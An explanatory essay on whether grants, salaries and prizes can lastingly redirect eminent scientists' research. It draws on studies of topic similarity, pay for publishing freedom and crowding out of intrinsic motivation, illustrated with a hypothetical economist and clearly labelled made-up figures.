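# Whether money can redirect the research agendas of top scientists

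## What it means to redirect a scientist's research

Governments, charities and companies that want a problem solved often try to pay accomplished scientists to work on it. They offer jobs, grants for a set topic, prizes, relocation packages, visiting posts and access to computing power. Economists and sociologists have studied many of these offers, and much of the difficulty is working out what the money changed. A scientist's research agenda is the set of problems he or she chooses to work on over several years, and an offer can change much else in a scientist's life without changing that agenda.

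Ruth Hallam, a hypothetical economics professor, designs the auctions in which governments sell radio frequencies to phone companies. A foundation wants to know how drug-resistant bacteria spread through hospitals. Its directors think the subject has too few people with strong mathematics, and they would like Hallam to work on it. They have to decide what to offer her and how to tell, five years later, whether she really took up their problem.

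### Four things an offer can change

Redirection means a lasting change in the problems a scientist works on. Hallam's research would be redirected if she learned some epidemiology, put the auctions aside and was still publishing on hospital infections five years later. She could instead leave her university for an institute that the foundation pays for, or take a chair abroad under a state recruitment programme and bring her doctoral students along. Either move would give her a new employer or a new country, but if she went on designing frequency auctions, her research would not have been redirected. The same is true if she stayed where she is and added references to hospitals to her auction proposals. That is relabelling, which means describing work one would have done anyway in the funder's terms.

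These outcomes can occur together. For example, a scientist who changes employers may take up a new topic because of new colleagues. Payroll and visa records show a scientist's employer and country, but a change in wording is much harder to tell from a change in topic, because an outsider sees both as text. The word "lasting" also matters, since a scientist can work on a funder's problem only until the grant ends. A study of Swiss and Norwegian grants, which Science|Business covered in *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*, concluded that targeted calls (invitations to apply for grants on a topic the funder has chosen) did not shift what scientists study in the longer term.

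### Scoring how close two topics are

Researchers usually measure a change of topic with a topic similarity score, which expresses how close a scientist's past work is to the funder's topic. Suppose Hallam's papers can be summarized in five words: auction, bidder, price, spectrum and licence. The foundation's call for proposals can be summarized as bacteria, resistance, infection, hospital and price, and an energy agency's call as auction, bidder, price, electricity and grid.

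The crudest score divides the number of words two lists share by the number of different words across both. Hallam and the energy agency share three words out of seven, which gives 0.43. Hallam and the foundation share one out of nine, or 0.11. The ranking is right, but the gap looks too small because the score gives "price", which appears in all sorts of papers, as much weight as "bidder", which is rare outside auction research.

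Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, dealt with this when he studied how medical scientists respond to targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used an algorithm from the medical literature database PubMed that gives rare shared terms the most weight. For each term $j$ in a document $x$ it computes a weight

$$w_{j,x} = \lambda_{j,x} \times \sqrt{1/f_j}$$

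where $f_j$ is how common the term is across all documents and $\lambda_{j,x}$ rises with the number of times the term occurs in that document. The similarity of two documents is the sum, over all terms, of the weight in one multiplied by the weight in the other. If we set every $\lambda$ to 1 for simplicity, a shared term adds $1/f_j$ to the score. Say that "price" occurs in 10% of papers, "auction" in 0.5% and "bidder" in 0.2%. They then add 10, 200 and 500. Hallam scores 710 with the energy agency and 10 with the foundation, a ratio of 71 to 1 where the crude score gave about 4 to 1.

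Myers illustrates distances on this scale with a scientist whose latest paper tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. At the average similarity between NIH applicants' past papers and their new proposals, that scientist's next project would be a vaccine for simian immunodeficiency virus, again in monkeys. A project one standard deviation more similar would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and one standard deviation less similar would be a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. So studies like this can be used to price mostly steps within a specialty, and the foundation is asking Hallam for a much bigger step.

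A more awkward weakness of the score is that it depends only on words. Suppose that, in her next proposal on frequency auctions, Hallam adds two sentences about lessons for hospitals that must contain an infection. If "hospital" and "infection" each occur in 2% of papers, each word adds 50, and her score with the foundation's call rises from 10 to 110 even though her equations are unchanged.

Something similar happened on a large scale in 2025, except that the funder wanted words removed. The NIH told its staff to request the removal of "DEI language" (on diversity, equity and inclusion) from grants that did not support such activities. NIH software sorts grants into spending categories by their text, and Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, examined how the edits affected the category for racial and ethnic minority health. Among continuing projects in that category,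 which kept their funding, 99.4% of those with an unchanged summary stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population.

To see whether the research had changed as well, reviewers compared the old and new versions of 70 summaries that had lost a population's name. In 49 the edit recast an aim or some other part of the study that concerned the population, in 20 it changed only the wording, and in one it rewrote the summary. Because a recast aim does not establish that the research changed, Xie and colleagues turned to clinical trial registers, which the 2025 review did not govern. Grants that had dropped a population's name produced new trials naming that population about as often as grants with unchanged summaries (6.4% against 6.2%). Existing trials from the edited grants dropped the population from their entry criteria more often,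 but the numbers were small. Xie and colleagues concluded that one cannot tell from the edited record whether the research changed.

Text is still useful evidence because wording usually reflects the research. Among new NIH grants with trial data, Black participants' share of enrolment was 60 percentage points higher when the title named Black populations. Text is less reliable when scientists have a reason to choose words that appeal to a funder, as applicants to a targeted call always do. Papers published years later are better evidence than proposals, and records written without the funder in mind are better still.

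### Comparing with scientists who got no offer

Suppose the foundation gives Hallam a grant and her published work then moves towards hospital infections. She might have moved anyway, because scientists often change direction without anyone paying them to. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers. Almost all mentioned lucky accidents, several described failures that had led to new lines of research, and several mentioned institutions that moved malaria researchers onto COVID. If we simply compared Hallam's work before and after the grant, we would attribute all such changes to the grant.

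The usual remedy has two parts. The first is to find a matched scientist, someone in the same field with a similar record who did not get the grant. Madsen and Nielsen used matching of this kind on British scientists; Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, worked with 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience, pairing people whose grants had aims proposed by the funding agency with people who had proposed their own. The other part is a subtraction known as difference in differences. Say Hallam's similarity to the foundation's call rises from 10 before the grant to 40 after it, while her match goes from 12 to 27. The effect of the grant is then

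$$(40 - 10) - (27 - 12) = 15$$

so half of Hallam's movement would probably have happened without the foundation. The method rests on an assumption that nobody can check directly, namely that the two economists would have drifted by the same amount had neither received a grant.

That assumption tends to fail because people choose whether to apply. If Hallam applied because she was already curious about infections (perhaps a relative fell ill in hospital, or a doctoral student brought her the problem), then she and her match were on different paths before any money arrived. This is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who accepts an offer rather than from what the offer does to them.

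In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, scientists who applied to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research moved closer to the topic of the call than matched scientists who did not apply. But applicants who won grants did not differ significantly in this respect from those the foundation turned down, so the comparison detected little effect from receiving the money. The applicants may already have been heading toward the topic, or the call and the months of reading and team-building that an application takes may have moved winners and losers alike.

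Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to remove selection by giving people no choice about the grant. They asked a national sample of US professors to imagine suddenly receiving a grant that they could spend on any project. They randomised the grant's size and length, and had the professors pick how it would change their work from five options, one of which was to pursue projects less related to their current work. Realistic differences in size or length (15–30%) changed the chance of picking a given option by only 1–2 percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant matters more for who seeks it than for what recipients then do. The grants were hypothetical and had no set topic, so this is weak evidence about how the foundation's offer would affect Hallam. It does suggest that a longer or larger grant alone would not draw her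 far from auctions.

A funder who only wants the work done need not worry if its grants attract scientists who were already inclined to do it. Finding an economist who was nearly ready to study infections and paying her to start may be excellent value. But changing the mind of someone who wasn't interested is a different achievement, and a funder who confuses the two will expect too much from its next, larger grant.

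### When a scientist accepts

In Myers's model of NIH applicants, a scientist applies to a call when the expected payoff exceeds the cost of entry, and that cost depends on how far the call lies from the scientist's past work. A fuller version for any kind of offer puts three gains on one side and three losses on the other. A scientist accepts when

pay + research funds + access > switching cost + lost freedom + lost reputation

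with every term measured against simply carrying on. Access means things such as data, equipment and colleagues. The research funds count at their worth to the scientist, which can be well below the size of the grant, since she can't take the money home and might have raised some of it elsewhere.

The switching cost is what a scientist loses by changing topic, such as skills, equipment, contacts and time. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. As an economist, Hallam has no laboratory to replace, but would have to become a beginner again. Part of the loss also seems to come from the field a newcomer enters. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) documents a penalty for changing discipline even in PhD admissions, when applicants have hardly any expertise, contacts or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter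 from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although that evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds for professors too, an introduction to the right epidemiologist could help Hallam more than a larger salary.

Scientists who work on somebody else's question give up some freedom to choose their topics. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, describes a model by the economist Scott Stern in which a scientist's satisfaction with a job is the wage plus the value of the chance to do science, which is greater for more able scientists. If freedom to choose topics works the same way, funders would have to pay the most to redirect the scientists they most want. Scientists can also lose reputation, depending on what colleagues think of the new topic and of them for taking it up.

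The table applies the rule to Hallam's two options over five years. The figures are fictitious, in thousands of dollars.

| | Electricity auctions (near) | Hospital infections (distant) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | +20 | +20 |
| Research funds | +60 | +60 |
| Access | +20 | +20 |
| Switching cost | −30 | −180 |
| Lost freedom | −20 | −40 |
| Lost reputation | −5 | −50 |
| Balance | +45 | −170 |

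The scientist would accept the same offer for the near topic but not for the distant one. To persuade her to take up the distant topic, the foundation would have to make its offer worth more than 270 to her, nearly three times as much. Measured behaviour is consistent with this, since Myers estimates that a 1% rise in expected funding moves NIH applicants' topics by only about 0.1%.

If the offer is a competition, the odds matter too. Suppose applying to the energy agency takes time that Hallam values at 15. With an even chance of winning, she expects to gain 7.5 (half of 45, less 15), so she applies. If her chance is one in four, she expects to lose 3.75 and doesn't apply. More funding attracts more rivals, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, so Myers had to estimate how much competition each scientist expected before he could say how strongly money attracts them.

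The rule also explains why relabelling is tempting. Suppose Hallam applies to the foundation, wins, and quietly continues her work on frequency auctions under a new title. Hospital data are no use to her, so she gains only the pay and the research funds, worth 80. Subtracting 10 for rewriting the proposal and 20 for the risk of embarrassment leaves her 50 ahead, whereas an honest change of topic would have left her 170 behind. She therefore has an incentive to relabel her work if the funder checks only the proposal.

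Payment can sometimes weaken a person's own interest in a task, an effect known as crowding out. The rule doesn't account for this because it treats money only as a gain.

### AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, "without unintended or harmful behaviours" in the words of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds such work. Funders want established mathematicians, computer scientists and economists because many of the open questions look like ones they already know how to attack. For instance, whether a training procedure set up as a game between AI systems rewards honest answers is a question for game theory and complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute). The institute's alignment team plans to turn gaps in current methods into well-defined problems within existing fields, then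 fund experts who do not yet work on alignment to solve them. In the terms of Hallam's table, the plan is meant to make a distant topic a near one, so that a theorist could take it up with the tools she already has.

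## Job offers that trade pay for freedom to choose topics

Hallam's table included a guess at what she would lose by working on someone else's question. Economists have tried to measure that loss in the job market, where only some employers let scientists choose projects and publish the results. If scientists value this freedom, employers who withhold it should have to pay more. Economists call the extra pay needed to make someone accept a less attractive feature of a job a compensating differential.

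More able scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom to choose their topics. Comparing average salaries at employers that do and don't offer this freedom therefore makes it look as if scientists give up no pay for it.

### Several offers to one biologist

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around this problem by studying biologists who held several job offers at once. A firm might let its researchers pursue and publish their own agenda because they enjoy it and will accept lower pay in return. It might also do so because researchers who take part in open science hear earlier about discoveries with commercial uses. That makes them more productive, and they may bargain for a share of the gain. Since these two effects push wages in opposite directions, the net effect has to be measured.

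Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes for economics students at MIT, gives the wage in Stern's model as

$$w = \gamma\beta_0 + \gamma(\phi\beta_s - \alpha_s)S$$

where $S$ is 1 at a firm that allows open science and 0 at a closed firm. The scientist's ability is $\gamma$, and $\beta_0$ is the closed firm's wage for one unit of ability. An open firm earns an extra $\beta_s$ per unit of ability, of which the scientist bargains for a share $\phi$, and $\alpha_s$ is the value the scientist puts on openness.

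Suppose, in thousands of dollars, that $\beta_0$ is 100, $\beta_s$ is 20, $\phi$ is one half and $\alpha_s$ is 30. Ben, a fictitious biologist with an ability of 1, gets offers of \$100,000 from closed firms and \$80,000 from open ones. Ada, whose ability is 1.6, gets offers of \$160,000 and \$128,000. Open firms gain more from able researchers, so more of them make Ada an offer.

| | Closed firms | Open firms | Open relative to closed |
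|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | three offers of 100 | one offer of 80 | −20% |
| Ada | one offer of 160 | three offers of 128 | −20% |
| Average of all offers | 115 | 116 | +1% |

Both of them would take a 20% cut to work at an open firm, yet open firms pay slightly more on average, because most of their offers went to Ada. An economist who could see how able Ada is would correct for it, but employers judge ability from interviews and references that never reach a data set. Stern's solution was a regression that gives each person a separate constant:

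$$\ln(\text{salary}_{ij}) = a_i + b\,S_{ij} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

Here $i$ is the person and $j$ the offer. The constant $a_i$, which economists call a fixed effect, accounts for anything that leads every employer to pay Ada more than Ben. The coefficient $b$ therefore depends only on differences between offers to the same person. In the example it is −0.22, the logarithm of 0.8. If we drop the personal constants, the regression attributes part of Ada's high salaries to the firms' openness, and $b$ rises to about +0.01.

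Stern found much the same pattern in real data. He surveyed biologists finishing a first postdoctoral post (a temporary research job after the PhD) at leading medical centres and universities. His main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people. For each offer he recorded the starting salary, whether the employer permitted publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the recruit could continue their postdoctoral projects. Without the personal constants, the relationship between openness and salary was slightly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and it became negative and statistically significant when they were included.

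Stern's 1999 working paper estimated a discount of about 25% for open jobs, meaning those that allowed publishing. For the 2004 article, Williams reports an estimate of −0.19 after Stern added further controls, and describes it as a discount of about 20%. Because the regression uses the logarithm of salary, −0.19 means, more exactly, that the open job pays 17% less than the closed one, or equivalently that the closed job pays 21% more. "About a fifth" is a fair summary of the published result, and 25% is somewhat too high.

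Stern found little sign that open employers made low offers because they were less serious about the candidate, since accepted offers resembled rejected ones. In slides for the same lecture, Williams adds that firms are unlikely to make idle offers because an offer carries legal responsibility. The discount was also similar when Stern left out universities, which differ from companies in many other ways. But open firms might have had other attractions that the survey missed, such as a pleasant city, and a sample of 66 people limits how many alternative explanations can be tested.

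The discount may also reflect career plans rather than love of science. A junior biologist who publishes builds a public record that helps in the next job search, so some of the 66 may have been giving up salary now for a better salary later. However, the discount understates how much scientists value openness if real firms share the productivity gain with them. Ben values openness at 30 but gives up only 20 for it, because his employer passes 10 back to him.

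Permission to publish is also different from freedom to choose a topic, since a company could set every question and still let its staff publish the answers. Stern's study has some evidence on choice of topic. When Stern ranked each person's offers by pay, jobs that let people choose their own projects tended to rank lower, as did jobs with strong research colleagues. This is the study's most relevant finding for Hallam, whose foundation would let her publish as long as she wrote about infections.

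### What a scientist charges for giving up control

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, built on Stern's finding a theory of which research belongs in universities and which in companies. They read his estimates as a pay difference of 20–30% of salary. In their model, a scientist joins a project, studies its starting idea, and only then discovers which line of work she would enjoy. With probability $\alpha$ she prefers the practical line, which moves the project forward. Otherwise she prefers something else, perhaps because it is more challenging or prestigious.

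A university lets her follow her preference and pays $R$, which is what she could earn in another occupation. A company makes her follow the practical line in every case. When that goes against her preference she suffers a loss worth $z$, and since she can't know beforehand whether this will happen, she asks for the average loss in advance:

$$w = R + (1 - \alpha)z$$

If a scientist would accept \$100,000 for a job where she chooses her own topics, would need another \$250,000 to work on a line she wouldn't choose, and would choose the practical line 60% of the time, a company that wants only practical work has to pay her 100,000 + 0.4 × 250,000, or \$200,000. The premium depends on how much she dislikes the work she wouldn't choose and how often she and the employer would disagree.

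A company cannot avoid paying a scientist extra by promising to let her choose her own topics. Once she has joined, its managers will steer her toward whatever is most profitable, for instance by buying laboratory equipment that suits only the experiments they want. Scientists expect this and ask for higher pay. Aghion and colleagues see academia as a way to make the promise believable, because university administrators gain much less from directing research. A foundation that set up its own institute and promised recruits the same freedom would face the same doubt.

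Whether control is worth the extra salary depends on the value of success. A directed scientist with a chance $p$ of achieving something worth $V$ yields $pV - w$ on average. A free scientist, who works on the problem only some of the time, yields $\alpha pV - R$. The employer does better to direct the scientist when $pV$ is greater than $z$. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that would earn \$10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. Success at the last stage is worth the whole \$10 billion, but success at the first is worth only about \$10 million if the chance of getting through the other nine is one in a thousand. The table uses the salaries above and assumes a 2% chance of success at the stage in question.

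| | Value of success | Directed scientist | Free scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage | \$10 billion | +\$199.8 million | +\$119.9 million |
| First stage | \$10 million | \$0 | +\$20,000 |

At the last stage of a research project, having every scientist on the task matters far more than saving on salaries. At the first stage, the extra pay needed to get a scientist to give up her choice of topics uses up the entire expected gain, so it is better to hire a cheaper scientist and accept that she may work on something else.

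Companies also hire fewer scientists when scientists cost more. In another example, a project has eight stages and a company takes it over after the first. At the second stage, the company finds it worthwhile to employ only about two people, who together have a 20% chance of success. University scientists, who cost nothing in this example, would have a 50% chance. The whole project succeeds 4.4% of the time, compared with 7.8% if it stays in universities for the first three stages.

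The same formula can help a funder decide whom to approach. In this example, Hallam's price would be \$325,000 if she would choose hospital infections only one time in ten, while a colleague who would choose them eight times in ten would cost \$150,000.

Grants and bonuses for academics who keep their posts are a different matter, because the academic still decides. Aghion and colleagues find that if the goal is to get every scientist onto the practical line whatever his or her preferences, it is generally cheaper to hire them into a company. A bonus has to be big enough to win over the reluctant, and the people who would have chosen that line anyway collect it too. With the numbers above, and a base salary that cannot fall below \$100,000, the bonus route costs \$350,000 a head against \$200,000 for direct employment. (The calculation ignores crowding out.)

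### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

The model assumes that all scientists dislike direction equally, but Sauermann and Roach (2014) found large differences among real scientists in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, a survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for free.

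*The Price of Silence*, an extended abstract by Sauermann and Roach from the same project, describes how they asked junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. The gap between a person's answers is the price that person puts on publishing. This method gives a separate price for each respondent, including people who would never have received both kinds of offer, whereas Stern's regression gives one average for the whole market. Its weakness is that respondents were not bound by their answers.

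Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015) reports that, in the full group of 1,900, the median candidate wanted 18% more salary to take a job without publishing, and 24% put no value on publishing. The median is close to the 21% premium that Stern's estimate implies, which is reassuring because Stern used real offers to biologists, while this study used hypothetical jobs across many fields.

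The spread matters more than the median to an employer filling vacancies. A company that forbids publication and needs ten chemists can look for them among the quarter who don't care about publishing, and pay no premium. Self-selection makes this easier. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science, and cared more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred academia. *The Price of Silence* even mentions scientists who seem to regard publishing as a burden.

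Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, asked for a larger premium to give up publishing, which fits the assumption in Stern's model that more able scientists charge more. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that more able life scientists expected higher pay whether or not the job allowed publishing, so allowing it did not make them cheaper to hire than others. A company that saves money by hiring people who are indifferent to publishing may therefore end up with weaker researchers.

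People also wanted more pay to give up publishing the more they valued recognition from peers or contributing to society, and less the more they cared about money. A scientist who publishes mainly to be noticed might accept another form of recognition, such as patents, which colleagues increasingly value. That would do little for someone who wants the knowledge to be public.

### From junior biologists to eminent scientists

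Everyone in these studies was near the start of a career, and none of the studies tracked what people worked on afterwards. They estimate how much pay scientists would give up for the freedom to choose topics, but they don't show whether a scientist who takes higher pay for less freedom is still working on the employer's problem ten years later. The estimates also may not apply to eminent scientists, and there are reasons to expect the amount to be either higher or lower for them.

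The main reason to expect a higher price is that Stern could observe only people whom both kinds of employer had tried to hire. Aghion and colleagues imagine two types of scientist, one willing to join a company for 25% more pay and the other unwilling at any wage. Companies would hire only the willing type, so an economist would measure a 25% differential and learn nothing about the others. Eminent professors are more likely than postdocs to be the unwilling type, because they have tenure and already choose their own topics. The link between ability and price is another reason to expect a higher price.

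On the other hand, junior scientists accept lower pay partly to build a publication record to show their next employer, and a famous scientist already has one. If that motive accounts for much of Stern's discount, eminent scientists might give up publishing for less money than postdocs would. I would not expect the same to hold for choice of topic, which has little to do with proving oneself to employers.

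An employer with ten vacancies can look for people who don't mind being told what to work on, but a funder who wants one particular scientist has to pay whatever that scientist asks. The averages in this literature describe the cost of hiring someone of a given quality, which is different from the cost of redirecting a handful of famous people.

The market for AI researchers offers a rough check. In December 2016 Apple, which had kept its employees' findings secret, decided to let its AI researchers publish. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Apple's head of AI research, said the aim was to attract and retain top people (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI director, explained the appeal: "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact". Apple could easily have afforded a 20% pay premium instead, so the change suggests that secrecy was driving away recruits whom money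 alone would not easily replace, as *The Price of Silence* would predict for top scientists.

Pay has since risen far beyond a premium of a fifth. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of \$100 million. Even a tenth of that sum would be far too much to explain as compensation for lost freedom. Such offers fit better with the last stage of the drug example, where the prize seems so large and so near that salaries hardly matter, and with rival companies bidding for the same rare ability. Several OpenAI researchers did move to Meta that summer, but they kept building large AI models there, so the money did not change their field. To separate pay for lost freedom from pay for talent, one would need data like Stern's, with two offers made to the same researcher in the same month, one from a company that sets the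 agenda and one from an employer that leaves it open.

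## Whether payment weakens scientists' own interest in a problem

Suppose the foundation meets Hallam's price and she starts work on hospital infections. The rule that predicted her decision ignored crowding out, in which payment weakens a person's intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Since the early 1970s psychologists have argued that people paid for something they enjoy may come to enjoy it less and drop it when the money stops. A funder whose money had this effect on scientists could pay for five years of work on a problem and end up with fewer people who cared about it than at the start.

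### An experiment in two sessions

Most of the evidence comes from variations on a single experiment. Researchers pick a task that people like, such as solving puzzles, and randomly divide the participants into two groups. They tell one group at the start of the first session that it will earn, say, \$1 a puzzle, and at the start of the second that the payments have ended. The other group does both sessions without pay. If the group that lost its pay does less in the second session than the group that was never paid, the researchers conclude that payment weakened its interest.

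In *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, the economist Constança Esteves-Sorenson explained to Madrian why a second session is needed. While the pay lasts, it may both make people work harder and spoil their enjoyment, and an observer sees only the combined result. Suppose Hallam would spend ten hours a week on a problem out of curiosity. Any payment cuts those ten hours to six, but the money also adds one hour if the payment is small and eight if it is large, so the observer sees seven hours or fourteen.

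| | Hours from curiosity | Hours from pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never paid | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Small payment | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Large payment | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| After either payment stops | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If payment weakens a scientist's own interest in a problem, a small payment reduces her hours on it immediately. A large payment increases her hours, and the loss of interest shows only after the payment ends. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, point out that experiments comparing people only while they are being paid can detect this crowding out when the pay is low but will miss it when the pay is high.

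*Crowding-out of Intrinsic Motivation*, by Weibel, Rost and Osterloh, describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which 180 school pupils volunteered to collect money. Pupils who received only thanks collected the most, those who received 1% of what they raised collected significantly less, and those who received 10% came in between. Weibel and colleagues object that nobody measured the pupils' motivation, so something else may explain the result. For example, the 1% offer might have insulted them.

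### Why pay might weaken interest

Edward Deci, the psychologist who ran some of the earliest such experiments, attributes the effect to people's need to feel in charge of their own actions. In self-determination theory, which he developed with Richard Ryan, a person who is paid to solve puzzles starts to see the payer as the cause of what she is doing. Her own reasons then count for less, and when the pay stops she has little reason to continue.

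A related explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their own behavior. Someone paid to solve puzzles may conclude that she does them for the money. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this "overjustification" hypothesis on children in 1973. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole added in 2003 that people also draw conclusions about what the payer knows. A worker offered a bonus may suspect that her employer knows the task is dull, or that few people do it well without extra pay.

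Some motives have more to do with virtue than enjoyment. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors would drive out people who gave from altruism. Bénabou and Tirole later offered a possible explanation, which is that people give blood partly to show others, and themselves, that they are generous, and a paid donation is poor evidence of generosity. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought the idea of crowding out into economics in the 1990s and applied it to a sense of duty as well as to enjoyment. Both motives matter for a foundation that hopes to interest scientists in drug-resistant infections, since some will work on them because people are dying.

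Each explanation suggests a different precaution. If Hallam would resent control, the foundation could let her help frame the question. Weibel and colleagues list shared decisions, jointly set goals and constructive feedback among the ways to strengthen people's own motivation. If she would take a large fee as a sign that the work is tedious, the foundation's directors could explain that they are paying because few mathematicians work in the field. If she would worry about looking mercenary to colleagues, money for data and assistants would embarrass her less than money for herself.

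### The dispute over the experiments

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 studies. They looked at whether people continued with a task when free to stop, and at how interested people said they were. On the free-choice measure, rewards for taking part lowered interest by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36, and rewards for reaching a standard by 0.28. An effect of 0.40 is moderate, meaning that a randomly chosen unrewarded person would show more interest than a randomly chosen rewarded person about 61 times in 100.

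Rewards affected people's reported interest much less than their behaviour. Reported interest fell by 0.15 when people were rewarded for taking part and by 0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing. The change in behaviour may therefore have causes other than lost interest, such as annoyance at losing the pay. Unlike tangible rewards, positive feedback increased interest on both measures, which is relevant to the choice between medals and money as prizes.

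Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found two weaknesses. The first was that none of the tests reported all three of time spent, output, and output per minute. If a participant solves ten puzzles in 20 minutes while she is paid and ten in 15 minutes after the pay stops, her time falls by a quarter, which looks like lost interest, but her output is unchanged and her productivity rises by a third.

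The other weakness was that the tests were small, typically with only 15 participants. Even if we assume 15 in each group, a difference would be statistically significant only if it were at least about 0.75 standard deviations, nearly twice the largest average that Deci and colleagues found. If the true difference were 0.40, fewer than one such test in five would detect it, and those that did would overstate it. Journals prefer significant results, so readers would mostly see the overstatements. Pooling many small studies averages out chance errors, but it doesn't correct a bias in which studies were published.

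Esteves-Sorenson and Broce then ran their own test with people who had volunteered to taste and rate cookies in return for more cookies, and who didn't know they were in an academic study. Some of them got an unexpected 75 cents per cookie in the first session and learned at the start of the second that the payments were over. While they were paid, they rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid tasters and worked 29% faster. After the payments stopped, they still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid tasters and worked faster. They spent slightly less time on the task, but the difference was not significant.

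The paid tasters did seem to write sloppier evaluations after their pay stopped. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce suspect that people were retaliating for a broken expectation, although this part of the evidence is weaker. To check whether the surprise mattered, they told another group in advance that it would be paid only for the first session, and pay again did not harm performance. They concluded that their results on output and productivity fit ordinary economics better than crowding out. Eating cookies for an hour is very different from choosing a research problem, but no more so than solving the puzzles used in the studies they criticised.

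The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Huffman and Bognanno's experiment with paid workers. A marketing agency hired 39 people at \$18 an hour to persuade visitors at a street festival to sign up by text message with a mobile payment company. At 1 pm the researchers told 20 of them that they would earn an extra \$5 per sign-up for the next hour only. The other 19 worked a separate stretch of the street and were not told about a bonus. The table gives average sign-ups per worker, calculated from the starting levels and hourly changes that Huffman and Bognanno report. The figures for 2–3 pm are doubled because half of each group was on a break.

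| Time | Workers without a bonus | Workers with a bonus from 1 to 2 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 am–1 pm | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 1–2 pm | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 2–3 pm | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3–4 pm | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 4–5 pm | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The bonus group's sign-ups rose sharply during the bonus hour and later fell well below the other group's. Each group collected about 12 sign-ups per worker over the whole afternoon, but the bonus group had started more slowly, so the money probably added a few. The difference between the groups was highly significant from 3 to 4 pm but not significant by itself in the last hour.

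Tiredness could have produced the same pattern, but 85% of the workers who answered a later survey said that they had never got tired from the bonus hour or that the lunch break had been enough to recover. About 53% said the bonus had made the work less fun after it ended, while about 35% said it had made the work more fun. (These shares are approximate, as the four answers add up to more than 100%.) Conscientious workers showed an especially sharp drop in sign-ups, whereas outgoing workers, if anything, did better after the bonus than outgoing workers who had no bonus. Huffman and Bognanno present this breakdown by personality as exploratory, which is appropriate for a sample of 39 people.

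The workers may have had another reason to slow down. A worker who feels she owes the company a decent day's output could reach that amount during the bonus hour and slow down afterwards, without enjoying the job any less. The difference matters to a funder because a scientist who has lost interest will not come back to the problem, while one who believes she has done her share might return to it later.

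All of these experiments test whether pay reduces effort or interest. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 samples covering 212,468 people to measure how much interest matters to performance when incentives are also present. In a joint analysis, intrinsic motivation and incentives predicted performance equally well overall, but their predictive strength varied by type of work. Each coefficient below is the rise in performance, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in that predictor.

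| Performance measure | Intrinsic motivation | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |

If science resembles these settings, a funder who pays by results should expect more papers but very little improvement in their quality. But more than nine in ten of the people studied were in schools or other education, and the findings are correlations, so some people may enjoy a task because they are good at it.

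Cerasoli and colleagues also report something like crowding out. Intrinsic motivation was less strongly correlated with performance when pay depended directly on results (0.30) than when the connection was indirect, as with a regular salary (0.45). But the 0.45 comes from only eight samples, and the correlation was just 0.27 among people with no incentive, so paying people did not, in general, make their interest matter less.

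The dispute is still open, but it has narrowed. Pay can weaken people's motivation, as it seems to have done for about half of the festival workers, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the older laboratory studies probably exaggerate how often it happens. Scientists might also be less vulnerable than most people. In *Strong intrinsic motivation*, Dessi and Rustichini (2015) found that interesting, challenging tasks that reveal something about a person's ability, as hard research problems do, can create a motivation so strong that money does not affect it. If this applies to scientists, a funder's money would not weaken a keen scientist's interest in a problem, but it would not strengthen it either.

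### Bonuses for papers and performance pay for professors

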